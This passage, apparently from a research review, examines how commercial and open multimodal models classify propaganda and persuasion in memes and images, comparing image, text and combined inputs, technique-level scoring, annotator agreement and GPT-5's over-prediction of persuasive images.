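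If a model can read the words in an image, the combined condition differs from the image-only condition only by giving it a second copy of those words. The difference between the combined and text-only scores is a better measure of what the picture contributes. Adding the image to the text raises GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.0 points but its macro-F1 by only 0.013. It raises GPT-4V's accuracy by 1.7 points and lowers its macro-F1 by 0.044. These differences still don't isolate the picture's effect, because the image also shows the correct spelling where the OCR software made mistakes, and it shows which speaker says which line. None of the three conditions gives GPT-4o the picture without its words.

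### Fine-tuned models learn mostly from the words

The comparison is cleaner for small fine-tuned models, since each takes only images or only text. Kmainasi and colleagues fine-tuned six image networks and four text models on each of two datasets, ArMeme and Hateful Memes. Hateful Memes is an English dataset whose makers chose examples that require both the picture and the words to judge.

| Dataset | Input | Mean accuracy | Mean macro-F1 | Range of macro-F1 |
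|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArMeme | Image | 65.6% | 0.267 | 0.198–0.402 |
| ArMeme | Text | 70.3% | 0.482 | 0.446–0.509 |
| Hateful Memes | Image | 61.5% | 0.470 | 0.380–0.510 |
| Hateful Memes | Text | 63.8% | 0.510 | 0.480–0.530 |

On ArMeme, the weakest text model scored higher than the strongest image model. ResNet-101, one of the image models, had exactly the same accuracy and macro-F1 as the majority baseline, so it probably labelled every meme "not propaganda". Uncorrected OCR errors in the two small classes may have unintentionally helped the text models somewhat. On Hateful Memes, models given only the image or only the text did little better than random guessing.

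Adding the picture to the words improved small trained systems only slightly. In the original ArMeme experiments, AraBERT scored a macro-F1 of 0.511 with text alone, and a classifier that combined its features with those of an image network scored 0.513. In the ArAIEval competition, the best combined entry scored 0.018 higher than the best text entry. Kmainasi and colleagues got a larger gain with Qwen3-VL-8B, which reached an accuracy of 76.6% with a classification head, compared with 71.5% for the best text model. But Qwen3-VL-8B is also many times larger than the text models and can read the words in the image, so it is unclear how much of the five-point gain comes from the picture.

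Studies of related tasks also suggest that models rely more on the words. Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024), in *Text or Image?*, found that only the text helped trained detectors of hateful memes on datasets they had not seen in training. Detectors that used text alone did about as well on these datasets as detectors that also used the image. An explanation method attributed 83% of the detectors' decisions to the text on average. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Replaying the Whole Story*, tested five trained detectors of false social media posts by blanking out the image or the text, or replacing one of them with that of another post. Accuracy fell far more without the right text than without the right image. Their explanation is that the text of a post usually tells the whole story, while the image shows one scene from it.

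These results show how much information a small model can extract from a picture after training on a few thousand examples. A commercial model has learned from far more pictures and may recognise a politician, a party symbol or a film scene that ResNet-101 would not. The fine-tuned models' heavier reliance on words is therefore a reason to suspect the same of GPT-4o, but does not establish it.

### How extra text can make the answers worse

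GPT-4o could already read most of the words in the ArMeme images, but its accuracy fell when it also received those words as text. It labelled about 786 memes correctly from the image alone and about 45 fewer with the text added. At least 6% of its correct answers therefore became wrong, and probably more, because some wrong answers will have become right.

There are several possible reasons. OCR software misreads stylised Arabic lettering, and its errors may contradict the legible words in the picture. It also runs captions and speech bubbles together, possibly in the wrong order. A second copy of the words gives them more weight relative to the picture, and the prompt's instruction to pay close attention to the extracted text adds to this. Alam and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

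Experiments outside propaganda show that wrong text can override the image in a model's answers. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions about images and added a written description that was correct, wrong or irrelevant. Each description followed a warning that it might contain errors. With wrong descriptions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 70.8% on questions about everyday photographs and from 58.9% to 41.2% on mathematical figures. The cheaper GPT-4o mini fell from 69.8% to 51.6% on the photographs. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet stayed about the same on the photographs but fell seven points on the mathematical figures. A description written to mislead is much worse than a few misread letters, so these drops are more of an upper limit on the effect OCR errors might have.

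Text can also lead a model to a wrong answer when nothing in the text is false. In *Moground*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured what they call modality distraction, in which a model answers correctly from one input but changes to a wrong answer when irrelevant material from the other is added. Their main dataset contains four-option questions about photographs, charts, paintings and medical scans, each with a caption. One commercial model, either Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote each question so that the answer lay only in the image or only in the caption. The same model then answered the question with the image alone, the caption alone and both together. The researchers kept an image question only if the model was right with the image alone, wrong with the caption alone and right with both, and they applied the reverse rule to caption questions. This removed about three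 quarters of the candidates. Two people checked 250 of the remaining questions and confirmed the single source of the answer in about 97% of them.

The distraction rate is the share of a model's correct answers from one input alone that become wrong when the other input is added. For image questions with an irrelevant caption, it ranged from 3.4% to 13.6% in seven open models. The rate fell when the researchers replaced the captions with unrelated or scrambled text of the same length, so the content of the captions mattered as well as their length.

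A harder set uses 125 human-written captions that mention the wrong options without giving away the answer. On this set, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a distraction rate of 9.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 had a rate of 11.7%, compared with an average of 27.4% for the open models. The two commercial models differ by only a handful of questions, but both were clearly less distractible than the average open model.

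Pictures can also distract models from text. On a set with harder reading questions, an irrelevant image changed between 0.7% and 8.8% of the open models' correct answers, and images distracted most of the models more than captions did. Models were generally most distractible when answering from the type of input they handled worst. Across 70 combinations of model, subject and input, the correlation between accuracy from a single input and the distraction rate was −0.90.

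Telling the open models that the caption might be irrelevant and that they should judge from the image did not reduce the distraction rate, which rose slightly on two of the three sets and stayed the same on the third. Step-by-step prompting raised it from 7.6% to 12.0% on the main set. In a meme, however, the caption is rarely irrelevant, and the answer often depends on how the picture and the words fit together. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues excluded such questions, so their rates show that captions can distract current commercial models, but not how often this leads to a wrong judgement about propaganda.

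### Removing and swapping the words

To isolate the picture's contribution, researchers would have to show a model several versions of each meme and compare its answers across versions.

| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Original meme | Baseline for comparison |
| Picture with the words painted out | How far the picture alone supports the answer |
| Words alone, typed without errors | How far the words alone support the answer |
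| Same picture with different words | Whether the answer follows the words |
| Same words with a different picture | Whether the answer follows the picture |

Human annotators need to label each altered version separately. In the invented hospital meme described earlier, the photograph of patients in a corridor is hardly propaganda without its caption, so a model that answers "not propaganda" for the photograph alone is correct. Scoring that answer against the original meme's label would wrongly count it as an error.

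Software can already alter a meme's words or picture automatically. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) used it to erase the words from memes, fill in the background and generate substitute words or pictures to make the memes harmless. The paper also asked a model whether the hate in each meme came from the image, the text or both. The model's answer is a further judgement about the meme, and may not match what determined its original label.

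No published study appears to have tested commercial models on propaganda labels with the picture alone, the words alone and both together. Recent tests often provide only the combination, as *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) did when it gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 the image and text of 354 memes. The closest studies either used political memes but no commercial models, or tested a commercial model on harmful content.

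#### Political memes without their words

In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) painted the words out of memes from three collections, one of them from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, and checked the altered images by hand. They then tested how well eight open models detected figurative meaning, such as irony, allusion or metaphor, in the whole meme, the picture alone and the words alone. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, averaged an F1 of 64.8% on the whole meme, 51.9% on the picture alone and 48.2% on the words alone.

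The effect of removing the words or the picture varies widely by type of meaning, which the averages don't show. On the 4chan memes, removing the words cut the model's F1 for irony from 65.4% to 23.0%, while removing the picture cut it only to 61.8%. For anthropomorphism, in which animals or things act like people, the F1 was 54.1% with the whole meme, 55.2% without the words and 16.9% without the picture. Propaganda techniques might also differ, since a slogan depends on words and the technique of transfer often depends on a flag or symbol. If they differ this much, a single figure for the picture's contribution would mean little.

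The best input also depended on the metric. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged all six types of meaning at once, its F1 was highest with the whole meme, but its accuracy rose from 64.7% to 71.9% without the words and to 74.3% without the picture. The model labelled nearly every complete meme as figurative, including most of the 495 that had no figurative meaning according to the annotators. With less input it gave fewer positive answers, which lowered recall from 82% to 54% without the words and 45% without the picture but hardly changed precision. Part of the higher F1 with the whole meme therefore came from the model giving more positive answers.

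#### The same picture with a different caption

*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of generated pictures in which changing the caption changes the correct answer. The researchers chose pictures and phrases that are harmless on their own, so that the harm comes from the combination. For example, a picture of someone eating with chopsticks is harmless with the words "lunch break" but counts as harmful with "strange food tastes", which mocks East Asian food.

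Without training examples, GPT-5.5 correctly classified 35 of 48 harmful memes and 43 of 48 harmless ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.811. Six open models scored lower with the same kind of prompt, between 0.459 and 0.673, mainly because they flagged too many harmless memes.

A stricter measure counts a pair as correct only if the model judges both versions correctly. A model that ignored the captions would give the same answer to both versions and score zero. On 457 pairs, the best combination of model and prompt scored 35%. If GPT-5.5's 96 memes were 48 matched pairs, it judged at least 30 of them (63%) correctly, because its 13 missed harmful memes and 5 false alarms could have affected at most 18 pairs. The 35% ceiling would then apply only to the open models.

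GPT-5.5 evidently used the captions, but this test cannot show that it needed the pictures. A language model wrote the harmless captions as positive phrases, while the harmful ones came from an older collection of prompts, so the wording alone may often have been enough to get the right answer.

Changing the picture while keeping the words tests whether a model uses the picture. Saha and colleagues used 1,050 such pairs from Hateful Memes. One pair uses a joke about a truck that comes with a dishwasher. With one picture the joke is about an appliance, and with the other it calls a woman a dishwasher. The highest share of pairs with two correct answers was 25%. GPT-5.5's macro-F1 on Hateful Memes was 0.717, but that score doesn't show how many of its correct answers depended on the picture.

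## Can the models name the persuasion technique, and do people agree on the answer?

Commercial models do much worse at naming the persuasion techniques in a meme than at deciding whether it is propaganda. People also disagree about the techniques, so some of the models' apparent errors come from the labels researchers score them against.

### From one label to 22

If a meme can use any combination of 22 techniques, a model asked to name them has about four million possible answers, compared with two for a yes-or-no question. In the 2021 corpus of 950 memes, Dimitrov and colleagues found an average of 2.61 techniques per meme and a maximum of eight, and 36 memes had none. Smears occurred in 63% of the memes, loaded language in 51% and name calling in 36%, while the bandwagon technique (urging people to do something because everyone else does) occurred in five memes.

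Three annotators labelled first the words of each meme alone, then the whole meme. They marked 266 smears in the words but found smears in 602 whole memes, so more than half of those 602 needed the picture to count as containing a smear.

The researchers trained several models on 687 of these memes and scored them mainly by micro-F1. This measure pools the decisions on all techniques before calculating F1, so common techniques dominate it. The best model, VisualBERT, reached a micro-F1 of 0.483, compared with 0.290 for always answering "smears". Its macro-F1 was 0.119, lower than the 0.156 of a model that used only the text.

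### Partial credit in SemEval-2024

*SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Dimitrov, Alam and colleagues, 2024) extended the English data to 10,000 memes and set two technique tasks, one on the words alone and one on the whole meme. It also arranged the techniques in a hierarchy. The top level is the three classical means of persuasion: ethos (character), pathos (emotion) and logos (argument). Narrower groups, such as "ad hominem" (attacks on a person) and "distraction", come below them, and the techniques themselves are at the bottom.

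A system earns partial credit for a wrong technique from the right group. The scoring program adds to each list of labels all the groups that contain them, and then compares the two extended lists:

hierarchical precision = |correct ∩ predicted| / |predicted|

hierarchical recall = |correct ∩ predicted| / |correct|

Suppose the correct label is name calling and the model outputs "smears". The extended lists are {name calling, ad hominem, ethos} and {smears, ad hominem, ethos}. They share two of three entries, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67, whereas ordinary scoring would give zero.

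Very simple strategies can do well under this scoring. A program that always answers "smears" gets a hierarchical F1 of 0.447 on the English memes and 0.555 on the Macedonian ones. Only three of the seven teams beat it on the Macedonian memes. The best English entry, which was trained on additional datasets and did not use the images, scored 0.746. The same team scored 0.357 on machine-translated Macedonian text and came last.

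### Zero-shot scores on memes

*LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (Meguellati, Zeghina and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the image and text of the SemEval memes and asked which persuasion techniques they used. It also trained smaller models on the 7,000 training memes. *BCAmirs at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to describe each meme, then trained a text classifier on the descriptions and the memes' own text.

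| System, English test memes | Trained on technique labels | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best contest entry | Yes | 0.746 |
| Abaskohi and colleagues, words and GPT-4 description | Yes | 0.705 |
| Meguellati and colleagues, words, caption and GPT-4o explanation | Yes | 0.622 |
| Meguellati and colleagues, words only | Yes | 0.558 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.542 |
| Always "smears" | No | 0.447 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 0.403 |

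GPT-4o would have finished between the eleventh and twelfth of the 13 teams. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than the program that always answers "smears".

GPT-4o's written explanations were more useful than its labels. When Meguellati and colleagues trained a classifier on the explanations alone, without the memes, it averaged 0.561, about the same as a classifier trained on the memes' words. Adding the explanations to the words and a machine-generated caption raised the average score from 0.571 to 0.602. GPT-4's descriptions also raised the score of Abaskohi and colleagues' best design from 0.652 to 0.711 on their development set. The GPT models' explanations and descriptions apparently capture much of what matters in a meme, even though the models label it differently from the annotators.

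Scores also depend on how many techniques a model names. Abaskohi and colleagues asked the open model Vicuna to name the techniques from the words alone, and it scored 0.154 without examples and 0.407 with five labelled examples in the prompt. Its precision hardly changed (31% to 33%), but its recall rose from 10% to 52%, so the examples mainly led it to name more techniques.

*UkrMeme* tested a newer but small commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, on three sets of memes. The first was 158 English memes from the test set of the 2021 corpus. The second was the same memes with the text in each picture replaced by GPT-5's Ukrainian translation. The third was 200 wartime memes from Ukrainian sources. The random baseline in the table assigns each technique as often as it occurs in the data.

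| Memes | Words | Image | Both | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 0.548 | 0.615 | 0.603 | 0.376 |
| Same memes in Ukrainian | 0.556 | 0.592 | 0.613 | 0.376 |
| Ukrainian wartime memes | 0.343 | 0.379 | 0.384 | 0.256 |

Translation made almost no difference, so the Ukrainian language doesn't explain the much lower scores on the wartime memes. Adding the extracted words to the image also changed little. Some of the drop comes from the different mix of labels, which also lowers the random baseline, but GPT-4.1-mini's lead over that baseline falls by nearly half, from 0.24 to 0.13. The wartime memes rely on local events and jokes, and many use no technique.

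The random baseline is also easy to beat. "Smears" is even more common in the 2021 corpus than in the SemEval data, so always choosing it would probably score at least 0.45 on the first two sets.

### From a yes-or-no answer to the exact words

*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) compared current commercial models at several levels of detail on the same Arabic and English news sentences and Arabic social media posts, without images. Annotators marked every passage that uses one of 23 techniques, which are grouped into six broad categories. A sentence counts as propaganda if it contains at least one marked passage, so the yes-or-no label, the categories and the techniques all come from the same markings.

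The researchers tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with step-by-step prompting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on all the tasks in both Arabic and English. Each cell below gives the Arabic score first.

| System | Propaganda or not | Six categories | 23 techniques | Exact words and technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.646 / 0.657 | 0.467 / 0.356 | 0.358 / 0.252 | 0.218 / 0.180 |
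| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.505 / 0.673 | 0.305 / 0.364 | 0.218 / 0.282 | 0.148 / 0.213 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.763 / 0.735 | 0.682 / 0.410 | 0.575 / 0.272 | 0.362 / 0.241 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with classification head | 0.778 / 0.732 | 0.683 / 0.449 | 0.582 / 0.392 | n/a |
| Always the commonest label | 0.380 / 0.419 | 0.558 / 0.196 | 0.466 / 0.162 | 0 / 0 |

The first column is macro-F1, the next two are micro-F1, and the last is a micro-F1 that gives credit for overlapping passages. Because the measures differ, comparing each score with the baseline in its column is safer than comparing scores across columns.

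Gemini scored 0.505 on the yes-or-no question in Arabic, about the same as random guessing (0.499). It scored somewhat higher, at 0.553, without step-by-step prompting. When naming techniques in Arabic, both commercial models scored below a program that always answers "loaded language", because that technique occurs in about half of the Arabic test sentences.

The commercial models compare better with fine-tuned models in English. On the 23 techniques, Gemini scores 0.282 zero-shot, while the Qwen model, fine-tuned on tens of thousands of labelled sentences, scores 0.272. Llama, fine-tuned with a classification head, scores higher than both at 0.392.

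The commercial models answered all the questions in one combined prompt, while the open models got a separate prompt for each task. Kmainasi and colleagues tested the effect of the combined prompt on the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. With the combined prompt and step-by-step reasoning, its Arabic yes-or-no score rose from 0.439 to 0.642, almost level with GPT-5, but its Arabic technique score fell from 0.238 to 0.188. GPT-5 and Gemini might therefore do better on techniques if asked about them separately.

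#### Why finer labels lower the score

A model can score low on rare labels even when it recognises them as well as common ones, for example when it detects 70% of the cases of every technique and wrongly flags 10% of the sentences without it.

| Share of sentences with the technique | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.12 |

For a technique with a prevalence of 1%, false alarms outnumber correct detections by about 14 to one. Most of the 23 techniques are about that rare or rarer in ProBel. Fine-tuning does not solve the problem, because a model can't learn much from a handful of examples. In Arabic, the fine-tuned Qwen model has an F1 of 0.798 for loaded language, 0.272 for exaggeration or minimisation and 0.033 for causal oversimplification. It scores zero on 11 of the 14 techniques that occur fewer than 20 times each in the Arabic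 test set.

The techniques also overlap. An insult can be name calling, loaded language and a smear at once, and a model that lists only two of them loses recall. According to *UkrMeme*, the open model Qwen3-VL-4B often confused smears with name calling on the Ukrainian memes and defaulted to "loaded language" in uncertain cases. A system can also name the right technique but mark the wrong words, which is another source of error in the last column of the ProBel table.

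### How often the annotators agree

For the three ArMeme annotators, Alam and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.528. Alpha compares the disagreement that researchers observe, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement they would expect if the same labels were dealt out to the images at random, *D*ₑ:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Two ArMeme annotators chose the same label 75.5% of the time, and their alpha was 0.528. These figures imply that labels drawn at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 48% of the images, mostly because "not propaganda" is so common. The annotators' agreement was therefore slightly more than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

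Alam and colleagues also report a "majority agreement" of 0.873. If this is the average share of annotators who chose an image's most popular label, the two figures together imply that about 65% of the images had a unanimous label, 33% had a two-to-one vote and 3% had three different labels. The last group roughly matches the 200 or so memes that the researchers dropped. Dropping them removed little of the disagreement, because nearly 2,000 images with two-to-one votes stayed in the dataset, where they count the same as the unanimous ones.

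#### What a perfect judge could score

If some majority labels are wrong, even a judge who is always right will lose points. How many depends on why the annotators disagree.

In a simple model, there are only two labels, every meme has one correct label, and each annotator independently chooses it with probability *q*. Two annotators agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.755 when *q* is 0.857. The majority of three annotators is right with probability *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*) = 0.945. Scored against these majority labels, a perfect judge would have an accuracy of about 94%, and its macro-F1 would be about 0.93 on a test set with the 28% prevalence of the ArAIEval memes.

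Suppose instead that 51% of the memes are clear to everyone, and that annotators effectively toss a coin on the rest. Two annotators again agree 75.5% of the time (0.51 + 0.49/2). But the majority label on an unclear meme is arbitrary, so no judge could expect to match more than 75.5% of the labels overall.

GPT-4o matched 85.2% of the labels on the two-label ArAIEval test, whose memes come from the same collection. Coin tosses therefore can't explain most of the disagreement, unless the annotators agreed far more often on these two labels than on all four. The highest achievable accuracy on that test is probably between 85% and 95%. GPT-4o's macro-F1 of 0.81 leaves some room for improvement, but a score well above 0.93 would raise the suspicion that a model had seen the labels in training.

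#### Agreement on techniques

Two people labelled the techniques in the 200 Ukrainian memes, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.406, even though *UkrMeme* uses a version of alpha that gives partial credit for overlapping lists. The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, a similar chance-corrected measure for two annotators, for each label.

| Label | Kappa |
|---|---|
| No technique | 0.776 |
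| Smears | 0.511 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 0.506 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.415 |
| Flag-waving | 0.358 |
| Name calling | 0.338 |
| Transfer | 0.279 |
| Loaded language | 0.149 |

The annotators agreed well on whether a meme used any technique, but much less on which one. The researchers attribute the low kappa for loaded language to its rarity in these memes, where a few disagreements are enough to lower the score. Rarity can't fully explain low agreement on techniques in general, though, because loaded language is among the most common labels in the 2021 corpus and ProBel. The annotators of the Ukrainian memes may have applied the label less readily.

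Human disagreement explains only part of GPT-4.1-mini's poor results on these memes. The two annotators' lists of techniques, compared meme by meme, had an average F1 of 0.643. GPT-4.1-mini's best average against the final labels was 0.270, even with hierarchical partial credit. Much of the gap could come from memes that use no technique. The annotators recognised these reliably, but Qwen3-VL-4B often gave them labels like "loaded language" or "slogans".

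In ProBel, Kmainasi and colleagues measured agreement between individual annotators and the final labels on marked passages using gamma, a coefficient that accounts for both a passage's position and its label. Agreement was 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English. Two annotators working separately would probably agree less with each other, since the final labels are based on the annotators' own work.

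The same applies to the 2021 corpus. Dimitrov and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.77 between each annotator and the final labels, which the annotators helped decide in discussion. The individual figures were 0.91, 0.83 and 0.56, so even after training, one annotator's labels differed considerably from the final ones.

### Agreement between people and commercial models

ArMeme had no technique labels until Kmainasi and colleagues added them with a pipeline of three models. GPT-4.1 and the open model Llama-4-Scout each used definitions of 23 techniques to list those present in a meme. Gemini 3 Pro then merged the two lists, settled conflicts and added techniques that both had missed. On about 150 memes that two people also labelled, agreement between the people and the pipeline was 0.77 by Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure.

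This is higher than any of the figures for agreement between people on techniques in UkrMeme, but it does not show that the models judge techniques better than people do, because GPT-4.1 and Llama were given the correct yes-or-no label and a written explanation of it along with the meme. If the label was "not propaganda", they could leave the list of techniques empty without looking at the picture. If it was "propaganda", the explanation probably described the technique in other words. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and people checked all of those in the test set and a sample of the rest.

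The researchers also unified the human labels before comparing them with the models' answers. This removed much of the disagreement between the two people, which would otherwise have lowered their agreement with the models.

AC1 scores also call for caution because they are very high for rare labels, even when the answers are unrelated. For a yes-or-no decision, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers, so this estimate is low for rare labels. This avoids a known weakness of kappa, which can be very low for rare labels even when annotators nearly always agree. But if people and models each name a technique in a random 5% of memes, they will agree on 90.5% of the memes, almost always because neither named it. Kappa is then zero, while AC1 is (0.905 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.90.

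Kmainasi and colleagues do not explain how they applied AC1 to lists of labels when they describe the pipeline. If they pooled the yes-or-no decisions on all 23 techniques, two sets of random answers averaging 2.4 techniques per meme would also have reached 0.77. If they compared whole lists, 0.77 would be much more impressive. Precision and recall for each technique, from models that saw only the meme, would settle whether the models can name the techniques.

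The pipeline's labels seem to contain useful information, since adding them to an open model's training data raised its macro-F1 on the four ArMeme labels from 0.43 to 0.51. But labels can improve training even if they are less accurate than an AC1 of 0.77 seems to imply.

### Noise or more than one right answer

Dimitrov and colleagues treat disagreement between annotators mostly as noise. When two annotations of a meme differed, it was usually because one person had overlooked a technique, and rarely because they disagreed about what to call it. Three annotators and three colleagues discussed every meme, and they had to discard only five because they could not reach a clear conclusion.

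If that is right, the remedy is more annotators and more discussion. It also means that the models' measured precision is too low, because some of the labels counted as false alarms are correct and the annotators missed them. Researchers could estimate the size of this error by mixing a model's extra labels with random ones and asking annotators which are correct.

*UkrMeme* says that disagreement "reflects genuine ambiguity in rhetorical interpretation" and not only error. A reader who considers a politician corrupt may see a blunt description where a supporter sees a smear. Applying the label "exaggeration" requires a view of how bad things really are, and applying "causal oversimplification" requires a view of what caused them. Two careful people with different views can keep disagreeing after a long discussion, and if they do agree, it may only be because one of them gave in.

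If a meme has no single correct label, a score against the majority vote measures how well a model matches the majority of one small group of annotators. A better test would be to ask the model what percentage of people would call the meme a smear, and compare its answer with the actual percentage. This requires many annotators per meme, but these datasets have two or three and usually publish only the final label.

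Annotators probably disagree both because they make errors and because they apply different standards, to degrees that vary by label. In the 2021 corpus, people who had missed a technique accepted it when a colleague pointed it out, which is good evidence of error. The low agreement on transfer and name calling in the Ukrainian memes is harder to interpret. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the same annotators label the memes again after a few weeks. Changes in a person's own answers would indicate errors, while consistent differences between people would indicate different standards.

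### Political side and source

An average score can hide a difference between political sides. If a test set has equal amounts of propaganda from two parties, a model that detects 80% of one party's and 40% of the other's has the same overall recall as a model that detects 60% of each. Researchers could check for this with the swapping method described earlier, changing only the politician, party or outlet named in a meme.

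Earlier work on news articles shows why the effect of the source should be tested separately. Dimitrov and colleagues describe studies that gave every article the same label as the outlet that published it. A classifier trained on these labels did well only on articles from outlets in its training data, which suggests that it had learned to recognise outlets more than propaganda. A commercial model can associate an outlet or a politician with a reputation without any such training, so a logo in the corner of a meme might influence its answer.

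Qwen3-VL-4B tends to find persuasion techniques in harmless Ukrainian memes, which could look like hostility to Ukraine. *UkrMeme* attributes this tendency to unfamiliar cultural references and emotional wartime imagery. Its dataset has no comparable set of Russian memes, so it cannot show whether the model would treat those differently.

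## Can the models tell how persuasive an image is?

GPT-5 recognises almost every image that people find clearly persuasive, but it also labels as persuasive nearly half of the images that people find unpersuasive. Park and Kim found this by testing models on images meant to support everyday advice. The images contain little text, so they also test how well a model judges a picture when it cannot rely on a caption.

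### Where the ratings come from

Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PVP*, built the dataset that Park and Kim use. GPT-4o wrote 596 messages on 20 topics, each urging one behaviour, and 27 reasons to follow each message. The reasons cover nine strategies, such as showing that the behaviour has a good consequence or is popular. For each reason, the team took one picture from DALL·E and one from Google Image Search. They then removed pictures that did not convey the reason or relied heavily on text, leaving 28,454 pictures.

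The 2,521 Korean raters each saw one message with up to 54 pictures and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each picture motivated them to do what the message advised. The scores depend on the message as well as the picture. Pictures for "Reduce your speed when there are many pedestrians" averaged 8.19, while those for "Do squats" averaged 1.70. People who already followed the advice gave an average score of 5.0, and others gave 4.3. Nobody checked whether the pictures changed what people did.

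Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict one person's rating from the message, the picture and a summary of that person's values. The rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.19, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. GPT-4o mini reached 0.13. LLaMA3-8B, a small open language model that the team fine-tuned on written descriptions of the pictures, reached 0.25.

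The raters' disagreement limits how high these correlations can go. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.151 for the ratings. If alpha is roughly the share of the variation that raters have in common, a judge who knew the raters' shared opinion of every image would correlate with one person's ratings at √0.151, or about 0.39. GPT-4o reached about half of that. A judge could exceed 0.39 only by knowing how that person's taste differs from other people's.

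### GPT-5 on the clear-cut cases

Park and Kim avoided most of this disagreement by keeping only pictures that all four raters scored from 0 to 2 or all four scored from 8 to 10. This left 562 picture-message pairs, about 2% of the dataset. The raters found 178 of them persuasive and 384 unpersuasive. Park and Kim then showed each pair to four models and asked whether people would find the picture persuasive, yes or no. The exact counts can be calculated from the class sizes and published percentages.

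| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 176 | 2 | 169 | 215 | 69.57% | 51.01% | 98.88% |
| GPT-5-mini | 173 | 5 | 219 | 165 | 60.14% | 44.13% | 97.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 158 | 20 | 183 | 201 | 63.88% | 46.33% | 88.76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 160 | 18 | 235 | 149 | 54.98% | 40.51% | 89.89% |
| Always "not persuasive" | 0 | 178 | 0 | 384 | 68.33% | n/a | 0% |

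GPT-5 gave only seven more correct answers than a program that always answers "not persuasive", and the other three models gave fewer. All four labeled images persuasive far too often. GPT-5 did so for 44% of the unpersuasive images and Qwen2.5-VL for 61%.

GPT-5's answers are more informative than its accuracy suggests. Its "no" answers were right 215 times out of 217, while its "yes" answers were right about half the time. A charity with these 562 pictures could discard the 217 that got a "no", lose only two good ones, and ask people to judge the other 345.

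The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen persuasive picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unpersuasive one, with ties counting as half. A model that always gives the same answer has an AUC of 50%, however often that answer is correct. Park and Kim report an AUC of 78.8% for a logistic regression (a simple statistical model) that predicts the human label from GPT-5's answer.

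The counts in the table give nearly the same figure. GPT-5 orders a pair correctly when it answers yes to the persuasive picture and no to the other, which happens in 0.989 × 0.560 = 55.4% of pairs. It gives both pictures the same answer in 44.1%. Counting half of these ties as correct gives 77.4%. The AUC therefore mainly reflects how well a plain yes or no separates the two groups, and is not evidence that GPT-5 can rank the 345 pictures it answered yes to.

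People who had not rated the pictures before also disagreed with some of the labels. Park and Kim recruited 141 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and their yes-or-no judgements agreed with the original labels 77.81% of the time. GPT-5 was about eight percentage points less accurate. The new annotators had different instructions and perhaps a different culture, so the figure is only a rough human benchmark. It still suggests that some of the 562 labels depend on which four people gave them.

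#### Does the bias depend on the choice of cases?

Park and Kim repeated the test on two larger sets with less agreement among the raters. On 4,531 pairs, GPT-5 had 93.99% recall and 46.01% precision. Its accuracy was 60.67%, below the 66.2% that these figures imply for always answering "not persuasive". On the middle set of 834 pairs, its accuracy was 67.5%, against 70.9% for the same baseline. GPT-5's small lead on the clearest cases thus disappeared when the raters agreed less. Five more open models, tested on the original 562 pairs, also had much higher recall than precision.

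The models over-predict persuasiveness even when persuasive pictures are not rare. Lee and colleagues built a balanced set of about 1,000 pairs from the DALL·E pictures. They compared each score with the same rater's other scores, so that a harsh rater did not make every picture look unpersuasive. Without training examples, four small open models found 81% to nearly 100% of the persuasive pictures, but only 50% to 61% of their yes answers were correct. Fine-tuning on roughly 800 labelled pairs raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on persuasive and unpersuasive pictures, from 51–65% to 72–75%. The bias is therefore fairly easy to reduce with labelled examples. Lee and colleagues did not test a commercial model on this task.

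### What the false alarms have in common

To find out what leads the models to answer yes, Park and Kim measured nine visual features that psychologists and advertising researchers have linked to persuasion. Park and Kim call these features "visual persuasive factors."

- **Colour and brightness.** Software measured how colourful, varied and bright each picture was. GPT-5 also named three colours that would suit the message, and the researchers checked whether the picture's main colour was among them.
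- **Layout.** One program predicted where people would look, and another marked the areas related to the message. The researchers measured how much of each lay near the centre or near the points that divide the picture into thirds.
- **Content.** They recorded whether the picture contained a key object named in the message, a person or readable text.

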